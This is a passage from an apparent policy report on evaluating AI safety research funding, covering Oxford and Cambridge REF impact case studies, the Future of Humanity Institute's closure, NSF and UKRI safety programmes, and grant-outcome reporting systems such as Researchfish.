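Oxford also reported that Open Philanthropy had committed $114.8 million to AI risk since 2015. Crediting the book with all of that would be a mistake. Some of the money probably went to the institute itself. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), lists a £1.6 million grant in 2017 that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk. The total would also include the grant that launched the Berkeley centre. If Oxford could claim that grant because a book had influenced the funder, and Berkeley could claim everything the centre achieved with it, both would be taking credit for some of the same results.

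Oxford's 2014 case study, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, relied even more on exposure. It listed Bostrom's lectures, interviews and advisory roles, and reported that 1.2 million people had read a BBC article in one day. The only testimony it listed was from a BBC journalist. According to NCCPE (2024), a body that promotes public engagement by universities, panels judged impact by reach and significance in 2014 too, so new criteria don't explain why Oxford offered more testimonials and parliamentary reports in 2021.

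The strongest evidence in the 2014 case came from Amlin, an insurer that had taken Bostrom's advice and then put £900,000 into joint research on systemic risk. Amlin probably found the advice useful, since it spent its own money on the research. But Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its existence, wrote that this research was useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute. If the institute had pursued the kind of impact that is easiest to prove, it might have done more work on insurance and less on the risks it had set out to study.

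### A field and a parliamentary group at Cambridge

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy* is about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012.

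Cambridge's six references have less in common than Oxford's. One classifies global catastrophic risks, another is about fairness between generations, and a third is about how science can reward creativity. Two are about climate and sustainability, both co-written by the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the centre. The last is the report on malicious uses of AI that Oxford also listed.

The title seems to describe academic field-building, which the rules exclude. Cambridge therefore stressed its influence on organisations outside universities and repeatedly used the word "non-academic". It mentioned two international conferences, more than 35 workshops and over 60 visitors, but only as background to that influence. It did not mention academics who entered the field because of a workshop, though they would interest a safety funder most.

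| Claim | Evidence Cambridge offered | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The centre influenced three non-academic organisations | Testimonials from two, and two reports that the third commissioned | Use |
| It brought about a parliamentary group and a draft bill for future generations | Testimonials from the group's coordinator and its co-chair | A counterfactual difference, in the view of people close to the work |
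| It put existential risk on policy agendas | Advice sent to the European Commission, event web pages, a UN report and a testimonial about a Finnish report | Mostly participation, with use in Finland |
| Dasgupta's work partly informed a papal letter on the environment | The letter itself | Little about the cause |
| The report on malicious uses of AI changed how AI organisations publish | Two official reports that cite it and a testimonial from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition | Use |

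The parliamentary group has the most direct counterfactual evidence in either case study. A paper in the journal *Futures* recommended an all-party group for future generations, and the centre's researchers then created one with MPs and peers. The group's coordinator said the group "would not exist" without the centre's research. Lord Bird, its co-chair, said that without the centre, his campaign for a Future Generations Bill would not have started and the bill would not have been drafted.

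Both witnesses knew the work well, but both had close ties to it. The centre had hosted the group's secretariat in its first year, and the centre's researchers had advised on the bill. Because the centre's own staff set up the group, this particular group depended on them almost by definition. It is harder to say whether they needed the research to set it up, or whether someone else would have started a similar group a few years later. The group's achievements are also less clear than its origins. It had held five events and launched an inquiry, and the bill was still a draft.

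Cambridge's six references do not include the *Futures* paper. One of its authors, Natalie Jones, was a PhD student at the time, and researchers at the centre supervised the work. Cambridge gave no reason for leaving the paper out, but the rule against research done solely by students may have contributed. If so, the REF made a student's work harder to credit in the case where it seems to have mattered most.

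Cambridge's policy evidence is weaker. It claimed a "significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but the evidence it listed was a copy of the advice it had sent. To support the claim, an evaluator would have to find recommendations in the white paper that matched the advice, then check whether others had made them too. The papal letter has the same problem. Dasgupta helped organise a Vatican workshop and spoke to the Pope about climate change, so some influence is plausible, but the letter alone can't show how much.

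Cambridge also said it had inspired the Finnish government to commission the report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. Sandberg lists the same report in the Oxford institute's record, as the product of a workshop that Finland's foreign ministry organised with the Global Priorities Project, which the institute helped run. Both accounts could be true, since one group may have given the ministry the idea and another done the work.

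### One report, two universities

The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had 26 authors, and Oxford and Cambridge each named four of them among their staff. Under the REF rules, several universities may claim the same impact, and describe it in the same words, if each one's research made a distinct and material contribution. The panel doesn't divide the credit between them, which avoids arguments over percentages but means nobody can add up the case studies to find the total benefit of British research.

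Oxford cited the report as research but didn't say what it had changed. Cambridge claimed several effects, including OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. It said OpenAI had acted "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", naming only its own centre, though it acknowledged elsewhere that the centre wrote the report with Oxford's institute.

OpenAI's delay is evidence that the report was used if the company acted because of it, but the testimonial came from Partnership on AI, not OpenAI. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, co-wrote the report, so they may have brought the idea to it rather than taken the idea back to the company. The other evidence of use is weaker, since the two official reports each cite the work in a footnote.

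Employment dates also complicate the claim. According to Oxford's own list, two of its four authors, Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, started their jobs there more than six months after the report appeared in February 2018. Sandberg says Dafoe joined the institute in 2017, so he may have had a different arrangement at first. The REF credits research that people do while working at a university, but in a small field where researchers move often, it isn't always clear whether their work meets that condition.

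### Credit for Oxford, closure for the institute

Sandberg's final report covers much that Oxford's case study couldn't. It lists ideas the institute invented or developed, including existential risk, information hazards (true information that can cause harm) and the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, whoever underestimates the danger may go ahead. Researchers have taken up many of these ideas, but the REF counts this only when it has effects outside academia.

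The institute's offshoots are easier to see. Its AI governance team became its largest and left Oxford in 2021 to form GovAI. A blog the institute started led to the online forum LessWrong. The institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also helped set up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. Oxford's 2014 case study mentioned the centre only in brackets, as something Bostrom's work had inspired. Cambridge's case study named the three founders but didn't mention Oxford's part.

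Many of the institute's staff moved on quickly. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg guesses that about 30% of them were offered longer stays. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that former staff now work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. One former staff member, Jan Leike, later helped develop training from human feedback. Oxford can't claim his later work in the REF, which is reasonable because he did it elsewhere, but a funder might well care that he had spent time at the institute.

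Neither account gives a placement rate or the number of people who left the field. Sandberg warned that his report was biased and incomplete, but he included a section on failures, which a university has no reason to put in a case study. He wrote that the institute had invested too little in its relationship with Oxford and had outgrown its informal way of working.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of the university's philosophy faculty. According to Sandberg, much of it stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to handle new hires and later froze hiring. The institute's closing statement says the faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford was collecting testimonials about the institute's success in the same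 year the freeze began. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Ough reports two explanations for the dispute. Former staff believed that the faculty had designed the freezes to throttle the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute wanted to hire quickly from a range of subjects. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, then concluded that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that it had closed the institute for lack of capacity to manage it, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

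None of this shows that the REF caused the closure. If anything, a good case study gave Oxford a small reason to keep the institute. But the university received the credit and any money that followed, and the REF doesn't require a university to spend any of that money on the group that earned it.

A good argument for this rule is that universities provide the buildings, salaries and administration, and that if credit followed people, a rival could gain it by hiring a famous professor just before the deadline. The drawback is that a university can keep claiming credit after the research group no longer exists. Under the next REF's rules, Oxford can still submit effects of the institute's research up to July 2028. GovAI can't submit anything because it isn't a university, and former staff who join other universities can't bring their old research with them.

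The institute's unspent millions were a clearer warning about its future than anything in Oxford's case study. A philanthropy should therefore not take a successful case study as a sign that the university supports the group. It would learn more by asking who can approve a new hire, and how long that usually takes, before it makes a grant.

### Choosing the best stories

Written accounts, unlike counts, can trace an effect through several people and explain how each step happened. They can also include evidence that must stay private, because universities may mark a case study as confidential or remove parts before publication. The company that employs Ines's engineer could therefore confirm his fix without making it public.

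The main weakness is that departments are told to submit their strongest examples to the REF, and these aren't expected to be typical. As in the career surveys, the failures are missing, so a department with eight successes from 20 projects may look no better than one with eight from 100. Looking at the best projects is reasonable for a government rewarding past success, since a few projects probably produce most of the value of research. It helps much less when a funder has to decide whether a group's next project is likely to work.

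Universities also choose who corroborates their claims, and people who have worked happily with a group are the most likely to agree to do so. A funder could correct for some of this bias by asking a group to list everyone it believes it influenced, picking several people from the list at random, and asking them what they would have done without the group. The funder should do this before telling the group that the answers will affect the group's funding.

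Panels may also give too much weight to good writing. REF 2029 (2025), the guidance for the next exercise, tells panels to judge each case from its text alone and to use outside sources only to check it. Auditors will examine the sources for some cases. A panel might therefore read that a university had influenced the European Commission without seeing that the evidence was the university's own letter.

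Case studies take time, too, because someone has to trace the effects, collect the testimonials and write the account. REF 2029's organisers have dropped the two-star quality threshold for the underlying research, partly because they found it burdensome and partly because it excluded valuable local work. They have also cut the minimum number of case studies from two to one for departments with fewer than ten researchers, and limited the main text to 2,200 words.

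Most of the other rules are similar to those of 2021. REF 2029 still excludes academic impact and uses the same counterfactual test. Under the December 2025 guidance, the criteria are again reach and significance. The funding bodies had considered adding rigour, and the University of St Andrews had told its researchers to expect it. The funding bodies could still change these rules slightly before finalising them.

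Universities will also be able to name students and other people who helped bring about an impact. The public database will include them, but the panels won't see the names, and the names won't affect the score.

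## What research councils ask safety grantholders to report

Research councils, which give public money to individual projects, expect a report from nearly every grantholder, including those whose projects achieved little. The councils' records should therefore contain some of the failures that are missing from REF case studies, for which universities choose their best examples.

Two public funders have run programmes close to AI safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran one with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the UK's seven research councils, ran the other.

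### Two programmes that meant different things by safety

The National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for research on machine learning systems whose safety can be backed by rigorous evidence. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. The NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $1.5 million each. According to ExecutiveGov, it spent $10.9 million on 11 projects in the first round, an average of just under $1 million each.

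*New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* reports that UKRI put £33 million into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a programme meant to produce systems that work reliably and that people have good reason to trust. Three universities ran a central hub, which the University of Southampton describes as coordinating six research nodes. In one call, UKRI offered up to £3 million for up to four further grants.

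| | NSF programme | UKRI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | $20 million | £33 million |
| Structure | About 18 separate awards | A hub, six nodes and further projects |
| Field-building aim | A community of researchers on safe design and proof of safety | Skills and a UK research community |
| Security against attackers | Out of scope | The subject of one node |
| Last regular report | Within 120 days of the grant's end | At least five years after the project's end |

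Both funders wanted to build the field, but they defined it differently. The NSF excluded work on defending systems against adversaries, while UKRI gave it a dedicated node. Comparing the number of "safety researchers" each programme trained would therefore mean comparing people in different fields. The NSF also refused proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, which helps keep out capabilities work relabelled as safety.

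The NSF said it would consider its programme a success if developers of future systems could explain, with rigorous evidence, why those systems were safe to deploy. That is an ambitious test of concept uptake, because many of those developers will work at companies the programme never funded. The NSF's reporting rules apply only to its grantholders, so someone would have to ask these developers separately. Neither funder seems to have published how many of its programme's students and postdocs went on to work on safety.

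### One NSF award, from proposal to final report

GrantEngine, a website that copies public grant records, lists an award of up to $400,000 that appears to come from the NSF programme. The researchers plan to test their methods on F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving vehicles with a simulator.

Their proposal had to describe the system's learning components, explain in plain language what "safe" meant for it, state the conditions under which it would stay safe, and include a plan for testing that claim. Tests on the small vehicles would meet the last requirement. Reviewers judged the proposal on those points and on the two criteria that the NSF applies to all its grants: intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are the potential benefits to society. Three to ten outside experts usually review a proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures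 could observe the process, but the NSF made the decisions.

Applicants can earn credit for indirect value under the broader impacts criterion. The National Science Foundation's examples of broader impacts include a stronger science workforce and more partnerships between universities and industry. Ines's supervisor could promise to train two doctoral students and teach at a summer school. But she would get credit for the plan before any training took place, and she would keep it even if both students later went to work on advertising software. None of the programme's four additional criteria concerns students or the growth of the field.

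The NSF expects each grantholder to carry out the activities they promised, but not to prove that those activities worked. It considers small activities hard to assess in isolation, so evaluators may do better to judge many projects together. This is sensible because a small activity, like the fellowship with 30 fellows, may involve too few people to reveal an effect. The supervisor therefore has to report that she taught at the summer school, but not what the engineer did afterwards, which will remain unknown unless someone studies the projects together.

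The researchers must report every year. They must also submit a final report and a short public summary within 120 days of the grant's end. If the date on the F1Tenth listing, 31 July 2027, is the end of the award, both are due by 28 November 2027. The final report can cover participants, publications, products and impacts, so it could include a student, a dataset and an influential idea. The lead researcher certifies the report's accuracy by submitting it. The NSF posts the public summary as the researcher wrote it. Researchers who don't report face delays to their other NSF funding, but the call mentions no penalty for an overly flattering summary. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures also receive the annual and final reports, so they can see more than other donors.

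The main fault in reporting on the people channel is again timing. If a three-year award begins in the same month as Ines's doctorate, the final report lists her as a participant but omits her later job.

### Where Ines would appear on the UK form

Lead researchers on UKRI grants report once a year until at least five years after the project ends, according to UKRI's *Reporting your project's outcomes*. In the same example, the supervisor would still be reporting when Ines found a job, and would enter it in Researchfish, an online system that several British funders share.

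Researchfish's *Help Text for each Outcome Category* tells grantholders to list everyone whose pay or research the grant supported, even partly, and to give each person's next established job. In 2018, grantholders had to enter each person's role on the grant, whether they were still active in research, and their new employer, sector, industry and country, according to the *Research Outcomes Common Question Set* from RAND Europe, the Researchfish User Group and Research Councils UK.

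One rule for all leavers would have settled some of the arguments about the Berkeley centre's six placements, because the centre would have listed its departing postdoc and research engineers alongside the new PhDs, provided the grant had supported them. It would not have settled the argument about safety jobs, because the form is hardly more specific than a tax record. The 2018 list of industries has a single option for digital technology, communications and software.

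Other effects of Ines's research would be harder to place:

| Effect | Where the supervisor could enter it | What the entry would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's training method | Publications, software or research models | Little |
| A benchmark the group shares | Datasets and models | Most of its users, unless she knows them |
| The group's idea enters a postgraduate course | Influence on policy and practice, which includes training | Whether the students use it |
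| Ines's job | Next destination | Whether she works on safety |
| The newcomers Ines trains there | Nowhere | Everything |
| The talk that the engineer heard | A summary of public engagement | Probably his fix |
| The younger student's choice of topic | Nowhere, unless the grant supports him | His reason for choosing it |

Until 2025, the supervisor could have reported the talk more suitably as an engagement activity, and in the 2018 version she could have ticked "Decision made or influenced" as its main result. UKRI dropped that section from 2026 to save researchers work, and for most awards it asks only for a single summary of public engagement when the grant ends. A funder interested in ideas loses some information, though perhaps not much, since few supervisors would have heard about the fix. Even a supervisor who had heard would have to leave it out if the company wanted it kept secret,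 because UKRI publishes most of what people report.

The list of research tools suits biology better than AI. Its options in 2018 included antibodies and cell lines, which reflects the system's origins. Researchfish began as a Medical Research Council project in 2008, according to Times Higher Education's *Impact tracking tool Researchfish to be closed down next year*. A safety group that reports few "tools" may have listed its work under software instead. UKRI also lets researchers attach one entry to several grants. This is more accurate than making them choose one grant, but anyone who adds up the entries grant by grant will count some results more than once.

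The most serious gap is in data on doctoral students. UKRI funded many through studentships, which had their own entries in the system. For 2026 it paused studentship data collection and made reporting optional for students already listed, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research outcomes and Researchfish*. A supervisor should still list a student whose work her grant supported, but if the student's only UKRI money came from a studentship, nobody has to record where the student went after the doctorate.

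Outsiders would also struggle to follow the careers of the people who do appear. UKRI's *Research Outcomes Collection Principles of Use* (2020) tells researchers to keep personal data out of their entries, and the 2018 form suggested labelling each leaver by their initials. This protects people who never agreed to have their careers published, but a funder who wants to know about a leaver's second job needs that person's consent and another method.

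### When the reports stop, and whether anyone checks them

The duty to report can last for years after a grant ends. Neeraj Suri led UKRI's security node, according to Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. The node's final report, TAS-S (2024), came out in October 2024. If the grant ended that year, Suri should keep reporting until at least 2029, unless UKRI agrees to close the award early.

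Researchfish, the system researchers use to report to funders, will shut on 31 July 2027, and its owner, the publisher Elsevier, will delete the data by then. Funders may keep what researchers have already reported to them. UKRI had only recently renewed its contract. Its collection from 1 February to 11 March 2027 will probably be its last on Researchfish.

OpenAlex's *After Researchfish* proposes replacing the yearly form with a system in which funders publish lists of their grants, researchers name the grant whenever they deposit a piece of work, and open databases connect the two. This should work well for papers, datasets and software, but it wouldn't track careers, because researchers don't deposit a record when they change jobs. A funder that adopts the idea should keep a short question about where people go when they leave.

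In both countries, the penalties are for failing to report. UK researchers who miss the deadline can't lead or co-lead a new UKRI grant until they submit the report, and UKRI withholds payments on a current one. Researchers must confirm that their entries are accurate, but UKRI's guidance doesn't seem to describe any routine check by an outsider. UKRI asked for automated validation when it looked for a new system. Software can confirm that a paper exists and names the right grant, but it can't establish whether the group was the reason a course used its idea.

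UKRI also uses the entries to argue for more government money and to find success stories, so it has no strong reason to look for exaggeration. A small audit, taking a few weeks, could show whether the data are roughly sound. If an auditor picked 60 entries at random, checked them with the employers or users they name, and found six that were wrong, the best estimate would be that 10% of all entries are wrong, with a plausible range of 4% to 20%.

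### Searching case studies for a funder's name

A funder can also wait until universities have written their REF case studies and search those for its own name. This costs grantholders nothing. The Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI, did it for REF 2021, and Samarasinghe and Pitrolino (2022), in *Exploring the breadth of impacts arising from MRC-funded research*, describe how:

1. They began with 6,361 case studies. Universities had asked for another 420 to be left out.
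2. Software searched the texts for the council's name, grants and facilities, and checked whether the council had funded any of the research papers they relied on. This left 782.
3. Staff read the 782 and rejected 206, because the link to the council was missing or too weak.
4. They removed seven duplicates, which left 569, or 9% of the total.

About a quarter of the software's hits were wrong or trivial. A case study might name the council because one author once used its facilities, or because a cited paper had several funders. A safety funder would get stranger hits, such as Oxford's case study on *Superintelligence*, which would appear in a search for Open Philanthropy because it names the funder as someone the book persuaded.

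Even the 569 cases don't show what would have happened without the council's money. Council staff decided which cases clearly depended on its funding, and another funder might have paid for the same research. Charities that shared the cost could run the same search and claim the same cases. Samarasinghe and Pitrolino then chose 60 of the cases as examples. In the council's main subjects, they chose from departments with excellent impact scores, so those 60 are even less typical than the rest.

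The search also misses real support, as they acknowledge. Nobody read the 5,579 case studies that the software excluded. An evaluator could read a random sample of 200. If four of those depended on the council, that 2% rate would suggest about 110 missed cases among the 5,579, enough to raise the total by a fifth. Because the estimate would rest on only four cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 280.

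Safety funding is easy to miss because it often passes through other organisations. Open Philanthropy paid for engineers at the Berkeley centre through BERI, so a paper that thanks only BERI doesn't show the original source of the money. The NSF programme avoids this problem by requiring researchers to acknowledge Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures by name. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, so a search for its funding has to include both the old and new names.

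### Whether every group should report the same things

Newer safety funds could write better questions for grantholders before their first grants end. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project. It doesn't appear to have published how it will judge indirect results such as students' later jobs or the spread of an idea.

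A research council could require every group to report the same figure, the share of its leavers who work on safety two years later. One argument for this is fairness, since a public funder has to treat applicants alike. The answers would also be comparable, so an evaluator could pool the results of many small groups. For example, MATS and ERA would have to count leavers who are on a second fellowship in the same way.

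Critics of such figures often cite the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012. The declaration mainly opposes judging a single paper or scientist by the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. It also calls on funders to consider datasets, software and influence on policy, so its signatories would probably welcome a form with room for more than papers. But their objection applies to job placements too, because a funder that scores a researcher's job by her employer's prestige makes the same mistake as one that scores her paper by its journal.

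The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, is a more direct challenge. Its ten principles include measuring a group against its own mission, allowing for differences between fields and avoiding false precision. A theory group whose graduates become professors may be fulfilling its mission and would still look worse than an engineering group that supplies company safety teams. The figure is also falsely precise, because in a group with four leavers, one person's decision can move it from 50% to 75%.

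Defenders of common indicators can accept most of this. Hicks and colleagues wanted numbers to support expert judgement, and thought they could help to correct reviewers' biases. A funder could require the same facts from every group (who left, when, for what work) without turning them into a common score. Each group could state at the start which outcomes it was aiming for, and reviewers could assess the facts against those aims. For small groups, the funder could publish only combined results, which fits the NSF's view that broader impacts are easier to judge across many projects.

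The remaining objection is that once the facts are tabulated, an official under pressure may rank groups by them whatever the guidance says, and supervisors will admit students with that in mind. Collecting the same facts from every group still seems worthwhile, because without them the official would have to rely on reputation, which groups can also game and which is much harder for an outsider to check.
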